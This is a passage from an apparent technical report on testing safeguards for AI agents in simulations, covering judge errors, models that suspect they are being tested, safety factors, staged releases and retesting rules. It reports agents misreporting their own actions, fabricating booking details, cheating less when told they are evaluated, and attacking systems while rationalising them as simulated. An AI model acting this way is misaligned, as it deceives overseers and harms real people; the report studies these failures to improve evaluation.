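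Within a single simulation, the tester can vary these things separately and use the result to decide where to spend further runs. If a tester tries W wordings with S seeds each, the variance of the average result is

σ²(wording)/W + σ²(seed)/(W × S).

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 4 points between wordings and 6 points between seeds. A hundred runs split into 5 wordings with 20 seeds each have a standard error of 1.9 points. Using 50 wordings with 2 seeds each reduces it to 0.8. For more complicated designs, testers can use a hierarchical statistical model, which accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* used one called HiBayES for its cybersecurity results.

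### Simulated users who leave their role

Language models simulating people make some mistakes that people rarely would. In about 5% of the runs in Singapore's environment, the simulated user started acting as the assistant. In one run, the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting, and the simulated user then offered to schedule it. Baek and colleagues say that these conversations usually recovered within a few turns and that scores did not seem to fall.

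Invented facts did more damage. In a flight-booking run, the agent said it couldn't find the confirmed reservation and asked for the details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued with those. Another simulated user offered to make the booking itself, which could end the run before the test reached the risky step. Giving the user model more facts about the scenario, and telling it not to go beyond them, mostly solved the problem.

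A tester should therefore check the simulated people's messages as well as the tested agent's, and count the runs in which the simulated people contradict the scenario. Repeating a comparison without those runs can also help, because a safeguard that makes agents ask more questions gives simulated users more chances to invent answers, which may explain some of the safeguard's apparent effect.

### Errors by the judge

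The judge may also be wrong. In the 2025 joint testing exercise, two language-model judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of assessments, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. The later Singapore–Korea test gave its judge narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on only 0.7% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 4.4% in Korea's.

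The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because a run had about 11 criteria on average. In Singapore's sample, the judge and humans disagreed on at least one criterion in 8% of runs. If Korea's disagreements were scattered at random, they would affect about 40% of runs. Most disagreements concerned interpretation rather than facts. In one case, an agent that was supposed to summarise a set of reports without their sensitive data never opened the reports. The judge counted this as safe handling, while the human reviewer said the risk had not been tested. Testers should report such cases separately, since an agent that fails early can otherwise look safe.

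If a judge misses a share m of real failures and wrongly flags a share a of acceptable runs, the true failure rate f can be recovered from the measured rate:

f = (measured rate − a) / (1 − m − a).

With m = 25%, a = 1% and a measured rate of 10%, the true rate is about 12%. If m and a are the same with and without a safeguard, the measured effect is 26% smaller than the true effect.

The problem is worse when the safeguard changes how often the judge is wrong. Suppose agents fail in 20% of runs with or without the safeguard, but it makes them talk more about company policy, which causes the judge to miss half of the failures instead of a quarter. The measured failure rate then falls from 15% to 10%, and a useless safeguard appears to prevent a third of failures. This worry is realistic, since one agent in the Singapore–Korea test told a customer about internal risk flags and then reported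 that it had not. The tester should compare the judge with human reviewers separately for runs with and without the safeguard. Reid and colleagues advise repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the base models or the connections between agents change.

### Models that suspect a simulation

None of these checks helps if the tested model behaves differently because it thinks it is in a simulation. Agents in the Singapore–Korea test rarely mentioned being in a simulation, and only did so in the flight-booking task. One of them couldn't open the booking site, decided it must be in a demo, made up the reservation details and set out to add them to the calendar. The run doesn't show what that agent would do if a real site were down.

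Recent models are much more suspicious that they are being tested. UK testers found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own audits looked for cases where this suspicion influenced a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

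Neither figure measures how wrong an evaluation is. A model that is equally suspicious with real customers might behave the same way in testing and in real use. To estimate the error, a tester needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, and how much its behaviour changes when it does. cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing about the size or even the direction of that change.

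*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment is limited by how much its internal states reveal about which setting it is in. In a simple version, an ideal observer sees one internal state and guesses which setting it came from, with both equally likely. If the observer is right with probability q, the rate of any behaviour that depends only on that state can differ by at most 2q − 1, which is 20 percentage points at 60% accuracy and 90 at 95%. The bound is therefore useful only for models whose internal states barely distinguish the two settings. It is also hard to apply, because a real classifier may fail where the ideal observer would succeed.

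A more practical approach is to add or remove a cue and measure how behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one line in one environment, but it suggests that the error can change greatly between model versions.

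Models can also behave worse when they believe they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The models discounted evidence that the systems they entered were real. Realistic surroundings may therefore not outweigh a prompt that describes everything as simulated.

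Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that misbehaviour can still count even if the model thought nobody was real. In their simulated replications of a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists motivated reasoning among the causes of the incidents. The belief that a situation is simulated can therefore be part of the failure, and a tester shouldn't treat it as an innocent misunderstanding.

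If a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is still fairly good evidence of a problem, although the rate may be too high or too low. Its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety. For example, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason was training or awareness of the evaluation.

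### Multiplying by a safety factor

After all these checks, the tester may still think that the real failure rate will be higher than the simulated one. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate p by a *safety factor* n:

estimated deployment rate = p × n.

The recommended n is small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a complex model of the real world.

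Suppose a simulation of the purchasing agents finds 1 fraudulent payment per 100 orders with staff approval, and the company will accept up to 2. Multiplying the simulated rate by n = 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.5, so the company can go ahead, but n = 3 gives an estimate of 3, so it can't. The decision depends entirely on the n somebody chooses. It may be more honest to report that the decision changes at n = 2, and then ask whether there is good evidence that the simulation is off by less than a factor of 2.

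The obvious way to estimate n is from past errors, but these vary a lot. For six GPT-5.4 behaviours in OpenAI's replay study, the right factor would have ranged from 0.8 to 21. In peralice's experiment, the factor for converting the rate with the added line into the rate without it was about 5 for Fable 5.2 and 1.1 for Fable 5.1. A factor estimated on the older model would have been far too small for the newer one.

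The formula also fails when the simulated failure rate is zero or too high. If a simulation produces no failures, the estimate is zero however large n is. The tester should then multiply the upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead, which is about 3% after 100 independent runs without a failure. If the simulated rate is 30% and the factor is 5, the estimate is 150%, which is impossible.

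A more serious weakness is that using a constant n assumes a fixed ratio between simulation and deployment. The earlier network calculation shows that this assumption can fail badly near the point where cheating begins to spread. For example, each simulated agent might see one neighbour's work, while each deployed agent sees three.

| | Simulated cheating rate | Deployed cheating rate | Correct n |
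|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 3.4% | 28.9% | 8.5 |
| With the safeguard | 2.5% | 4.7% | 1.9 |

A company that had measured n = 1.9 with the safeguard in place would predict 6.5% cheating without it, less than a quarter of the true rate. It would also estimate that the safeguard reduces cheating by under 2 percentage points, when the real reduction is 24. A single n works even less well when a population has two steady states. In an earlier example, the same agents settled at either 2.9% or 80% depending on how they started. The correct n would be either 1 or about 28, and any value in between would match neither outcome.

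The alternative is to run the simulation for every plausible ecosystem and report the range. In this example the tester would try one, three and six neighbours, and report that cheating lies between 2.5% and 13.8% with the safeguard and between 3.4% and 42.5% without it. This takes more work than choosing a single n, but it shows that the safeguard helps in all three cases and that the amount of cheating depends on the number of neighbours, which the company can measure or even control.

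But a range covers only the ecosystems the tester thought of. It also doesn't account for errors that every run shares, such as a lenient judge or a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. It is still reasonable to correct for these shared errors by multiplying by a factor, provided there is some evidence for its size. If human reviewers find that the judge misses a third of failures in every ecosystem and raises no false alarms, the tester can multiply both ends of the range by 1.5.

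## Deciding on release and when to test again

A company that has tested its agents in several plausible ecosystems has a range of outcomes but must make one decision. Suppose the company with the purchasing agents will accept at most 2 fraudulent payments per 100 orders, and its simulations give these averages.

| Ecosystem | Fraud with staff approval | Fraud without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one vendor's agents | 0.4 | 0.9 |
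| Several vendors' agents | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Several vendors' agents and more fraudsters | 1.6 | 4.0 |

With approval, fraud stays below the limit in every row, so the company can release the agents. If the 95% interval around the 1.6 is ±0.3, the upper end of 1.9 is also acceptable. Without approval, fraud is low enough only in the first ecosystem, so the company would have to show that its marketplace resembles that one and notice if it no longer did.

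### Stating what the result covers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines an estimand by its population, treatment, comparator and outcome, plus any variables the analysis conditions on. Researchers should fix all of these before collecting data. The guidelines also give a template for reporting a result, which ends by naming the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence. They cover only trials that measure effects on people, and nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research. But the template also suits a safeguard for AI agents:

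> This result applies to 20 purchasing agents running model version M and placing orders under $5,000 in marketplace Y. Over 60 days, requiring staff approval for payments to unfamiliar suppliers prevents 0.5 to 2.4 fraudulent payments per 100 orders, compared with no approval. With approval, there are still 0.4 to 1.6 fraudulent payments per 100 orders. These ranges cover three mixes of other agents. Larger orders, other marketplaces and conditions outside the limits below need new evidence.

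The statement describes the effect of *requiring* approval. The guidelines distinguish the effect of assigning a treatment from its effect on people who use it. Careful review might prevent more fraud than the figures indicate, but the company can only require approval and can't guarantee that staff read every request.

The limits might look like this.

| Condition | Tested range | Trigger for a new test |
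|---|---|---|
| Share of orders in which the seller is another vendor's agent | Up to 80% | 75% |
| Suppliers each agent deals with in a week | Up to 15 | 13 |
| Approval requests per reviewer per day | Up to 100 | 90 |
| Fraud attempts per 100 orders | Up to 10 | 8 |
| The agents' tools | Search, messaging, payment | Any new tool |
| The company's model | Version M | Any new version |
| Other agents' models | Four named models | An update to any model behind more than 10% of orders |
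| Fraudulent payments | 0.4 to 1.6 per 100 orders | 17 in a week of 1,000 orders |

The numerical thresholds that trigger a new test lie inside the tested range because testing takes time. Suppose the tested range ends at 15 suppliers per agent, the number grows by two a month, and a test takes a month. A threshold of 13 then produces a new result just as the number reaches 15.

The trigger in the last row is the outcome itself, 17 or more frauds in a week. At a true rate of 0.9 frauds per 100 orders, this would happen by chance in about one week out of 90. At a rate of 2 per 100, it would happen in about 78% of weeks. Unlike the other triggers, this one can catch changes that nobody thought to list. However, it works only after people have lost money and someone has discovered the fraud, while the other triggers can give earlier warning.

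The company's next step depends on what changed. If the only change is the mix of familiar situations that agents see, reweighting the old result may be enough. If there is a new tool or model version, the company needs to measure again how the agents respond. If fraudsters have found a new method, the company needs to add it to the simulation.

The company can also enforce some conditions instead of monitoring them. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe existing limits on how far agents can delegate tasks, how many can run at once in a session and how widely a fault can spread. A cap of 15 suppliers per agent would keep the number of suppliers within the tested range.

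When a company runs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, it can cap almost anything. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules, which could require notice of model updates. In an open environment nobody has to give notice, so the company could send its main counterparties the same harmless test messages each week and look for changes in the replies. This would miss an update that affects only rarer situations.

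### Staged release as an experiment

In a staged release, a company gives a new system or safeguard to some users before the rest. If it chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with the others and estimate the effect in real use. The simplest method is to randomise individual users or agents, but this gives a biased estimate when they affect one another.

*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) distinguishes two ways that treating one unit can affect another unit's outcome. In *spillover*, the treatment affects the other unit's outcome directly, as when an agent with a safeguard posts a warning that its teammates read. In *contagion*, the treatment changes the first unit's outcome, which then affects the other unit's. For example, an agent that cheats less because of a safeguard leaves fewer cheats for its teammates to copy. In both cases,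 the agents without the safeguard no longer show what would happen if no agent had it.

The earlier network calculation shows how large the bias can be. Each agent sees three neighbours, and the safeguard halves the cheating rate among agents that see a cheat, from 44% to 22%.

| Who gets the safeguard | Cheating with it | Cheating without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of agents, at random | 14.2% | 27.6% | 13 points |
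| 50% of agents, at random | 8.2% | 14.9% | 7 points |
| 95% of agents, at random | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3 points |
| Every agent in half of the separate networks | 4.7% | 28.9% | 24 points |

The decision is whether to give the safeguard to every agent or to none, so the last row gives the relevant effect. In the other rows, agents with and without the safeguard see the same mix of neighbours. Comparing them measures how the safeguard changes an agent's response to a cheat, but not the effect of all agents encountering fewer cheats. If a company expanded the release from 5% to 95% of agents, the apparent effect would shrink from 13 points to 3, while cheating in the whole population fell from 27% to 5%.

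Interference can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose approval prevents 3.2 frauds per 100 orders for the agents that have it, but some fraudsters move on to other agents. In a simple linear model,

fraud per 100 orders = 4 − 3.2Z + 0.8ρ,

where Z is 1 if the agent has the approval rule and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of its competitors that have it. If half the agents get the rule at random, ρ is 0.5 for everyone. Agents with the rule then suffer 1.2 frauds per 100 orders and the others 4.4, a difference of 3.2. But if every agent gets the rule, fraud falls only from 4 to 1.6, so the true effect is 2.4 and the experiment overstates it by a third. Randomising whole marketplaces removes this bias if they are separate. If a tenth of each agent's competitors are in other marketplaces, it gives 2.5, which is close.

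#### The Airbnb fee experiment

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias on Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, the company charged guests higher fees on some listings than on others. The researchers had grouped the 2.6 million listings in the experiment into clusters of at most 1,000, putting together listings that guests tended to view in the same search session. They assigned fees to each listing separately in a random quarter of the clusters, and to each cluster as a whole in the rest.

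Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were randomised individually, but by 0.277 when whole clusters were randomised, so about 20% of the first estimate was bias. The bias probably arose because guests who saw both kinds of listing switched to the cheaper ones, which they couldn't do if all fees rose. Guests could still switch between clusters, so 20% is a minimum. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the overstatement in online markets can reach 100%.

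The hosts probably contributed little to this interference, since only about a fifth of them had searched in their own area in the month before the experiment, and about a fifth had looked at someone else's listing there. AI agents could likewise interfere with each other without communicating, by competing for the same suppliers or customers.

#### Choosing the groups

Groups should contain the agents that affect each other most. These might be teams that share files for a company's internal agents, or marketplaces or regions for purchasing agents. Holtz and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, randomising whole groups never increases the bias as long as direct effects all have one sign and effects on others all have one sign. But the bias barely falls if the groups ignore who competes with whom.

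Randomising groups also gives much less precise estimates than randomising individual agents. If the outcomes of 100 agents in a group have a correlation of 0.05, they provide about as much information as 17 independent agents. Analysing them as 100 independent agents would make the result look far more certain than it is. A company with only four regions may not be able to get a useful estimate of the effect.

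One alternative is a *switchback* experiment, in which the company randomly turns the safeguard on or off for the whole market, for example each week. Holtz and colleagues warn that this works badly if effects carry over from one period to the next. That would happen with agents that have long memories, since one that saw a cheat accepted last week might still copy it this week. In *two-sided randomisation*, the company randomly assigns both buyers and sellers to groups and applies the treatment only when both are in the treated group. This works for a payment check that can apply to a particular pair, but not for a new model that an agent uses with everyone.

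### What a limited release cannot show

Even a pilot with an accurate comparison can be a poor guide to full-scale use, because the ecosystem may change as the system spreads. Suppose each agent in the network calculation works with six others. If only one of the six runs the new model and the rest never cheat, the cheating rate in the pilot is 3.4%. If all six run the new model, the rate rises to 42.5%. A company can reduce this problem by releasing the model to every agent in a few separate groups instead of to a few agents in every group. It can also randomly vary the share of agents that run the new model in each group and measure how cheating changes with that share.

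Attackers may ignore a pilot because it isn't worth their effort. If a way around the approval rule costs $100,000 to develop and earns $5,000 a month per region, it would earn $60,000 over a year in a one-region pilot, but $1.2 million in a release across 20 regions. The rule may therefore work well in the pilot only because fraudsters haven't yet tried to beat it. Paying testers to attack the pilot can partly make up for this.

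Pilots also miss rare failures. Even if none occurs in 30,000 orders, there could plausibly be up to 100 a month once the company handles a million orders a month. Slow reactions, such as staff losing practice or rival companies changing their own agents, are equally hard to see. The company should therefore keep monitoring after the last stage of the release and keep the ability to reverse it.

### Reusing results under the EU Code of Practice

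AI companies update their models often, and repeating every test each time would be expensive. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025 version) sets out when a provider may rely partly on an older model's assessment. The chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and to *systemic risks*, which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

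For each risk, the provider compares the new model with a *safe reference model*. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed the full risk assessment. The provider must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three criteria:

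1. After going through the process for identifying risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for this risk than with the reference model.
2. On all relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
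3. The provider knows of no difference in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. It also has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

(*Affordances* include the tools and computing power a model can use.) The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

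If a model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update the report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. The provider still has to do its own evaluations and monitoring, and justify the comparison in the report. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

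#### Whether the ecosystem counts

The chapter's list of possible risk sources does cover the ecosystem. It includes interactions with other AI systems, collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems, and the number of users. A provider has to consider these sources when it identifies risks, so if agents could cause harm together in a new way, the first criterion might not be met.

The other two criteria depend mainly on the model's scores and on differences the provider already knows about, and neither requires testing the model among other agents. Vaid's cheating results show why this matters, although cheating on code tests is not itself a systemic risk. When no cheat was visible, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra, but when one accepted cheat was visible, it cheated much more often. A provider that ran only the first test would know of no difference that counted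 against gpt-4.1.

The rule can also miss a change that makes both models more dangerous, because it only compares them with each other. If attackers learn to combine agents in a new way, the new model may still be no riskier than the reference. The provider should then withdraw the reference's status, but it can do so only if it has noticed the change.

The chapter exempts a provider from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, presumably because stealing the less capable model would give a thief little that isn't already available. As other companies release more capable open-weight models, the exemption will cover more models, including ones that haven't changed.

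#### Monitoring and updates

After release, the provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies, affordances and effects. If it runs products built on the model, it must also monitor the model within those products. Suggested methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs, rewards for reporting flaws, and watching public forums and known malware. The chapter doesn't specifically require monitoring of interactions between agents. Its examples of possible safeguards include agent identification, special communication protocols, incident-monitoring tools, and expanding access gradually based on monitoring results.

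The provider's report contains the closest thing to the scope statement above. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update the report. Other grounds for an update include a new tool, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and developments that undermine the external validity of past evaluations. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must do a full assessment before the changed version goes on the market.

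These duties could cover most of the triggers in the purchasing example, but providers write their own conditions and have considerable freedom over how precise to make them. "Significant changes in the agent ecosystem" would be almost impossible to check, whereas "more than 75% of orders involve another vendor's agent" can be measured. The scheduled update does not solve this problem, because a provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. An unchanged model in a very different ecosystem could therefore go without an update unless the provider noticed a problem.

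### The Singapore Consensus

The companion report by Bengio and colleagues addresses groups of agents more directly. Three of its ten principles for managing AI agents bear on when a test result expires. One, *validated deployment*, covers testing and release. Another, *runtime assurance*, covers the period after release, when an agent that keeps memories and takes in new information may stop behaving as it did when its developers validated it. Someone must check that the agent still has the validated properties, using monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

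*Multi-agent stability* means resilience against failures that arise from interaction. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and consider how errors could spread, accumulate or feed back. Deployers should test agents together even if each has already passed a safety evaluation. Deployments that share a model or tool can fail at the same time, so the report also calls for developers and deployers to share responsibility for testing across them.

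This fits the evidence on copying and order effects better than comparing two models' scores does. But these principles set no pass marks, and they don't specify how many agents to include, which ecosystems to try or how large a change should trigger a new test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent practices are less mature than some others and still a subject of research.

### How often to test again

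Testing too rarely leaves a company relying on stale results, while testing too often wastes money and delays useful updates. A rough calculation helps to find the balance. Let a new test cost C, let changes that invalidate the result occur at an average rate of λ per month, and let each month of relying on a wrong result cost L. With a test every T months, a change goes unnoticed for about T/2 months on average, so the monthly cost is roughly

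C/T + λLT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2C/(λL)).

If a test costs $40,000, a change that invalidates the result occurs every ten months on average, and a stale result costs $50,000 a month, the best interval between tests is four months, and the total cost is about $20,000 a month. If triggers immediately catch three quarters of the changes, the best interval for scheduled tests doubles to eight months. Scheduled tests and the remaining stale results then cost $10,000 a month, and triggered tests cost another $3,000. Triggers save $7,000 a month before counting false alarms, each of which costs a full test. More than about one false alarm every six months would cancel the saving, so the company shouldn't make the triggers too sensitive.

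The formula only makes sense for losses that build up gradually. If a stale result could lead to an irreversible disaster, the company should test before any change it controls, and restrict the system when a trigger fires instead of waiting for the new result. The company also has to allow enough time for testing. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a company that updated its model every month and retested each time would be testing almost constantly.

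Evaluators also have good reason to keep a test unchanged. If the tasks, graders and simulated agents change every few months, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or an easier test. Companies also find it hard to prepare for a standard that keeps changing. But developers can learn to do well on a fixed test, and its simulated ecosystem will gradually stop resembling the real one.

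A sensible compromise is to split the evaluation into two parts. One stays fixed and tests the model alone or under standard exposures, such as zero, one and three accepted cheats, so that people can compare results over several years. The other represents the current ecosystem and has an expiry date. When testers replace it, they should run the same set of models on the old and new versions. If a model's fraud rate is 1% on the old version and 1.6% on the new one, the new version is harder for that model, but the ratio may be different for other models.
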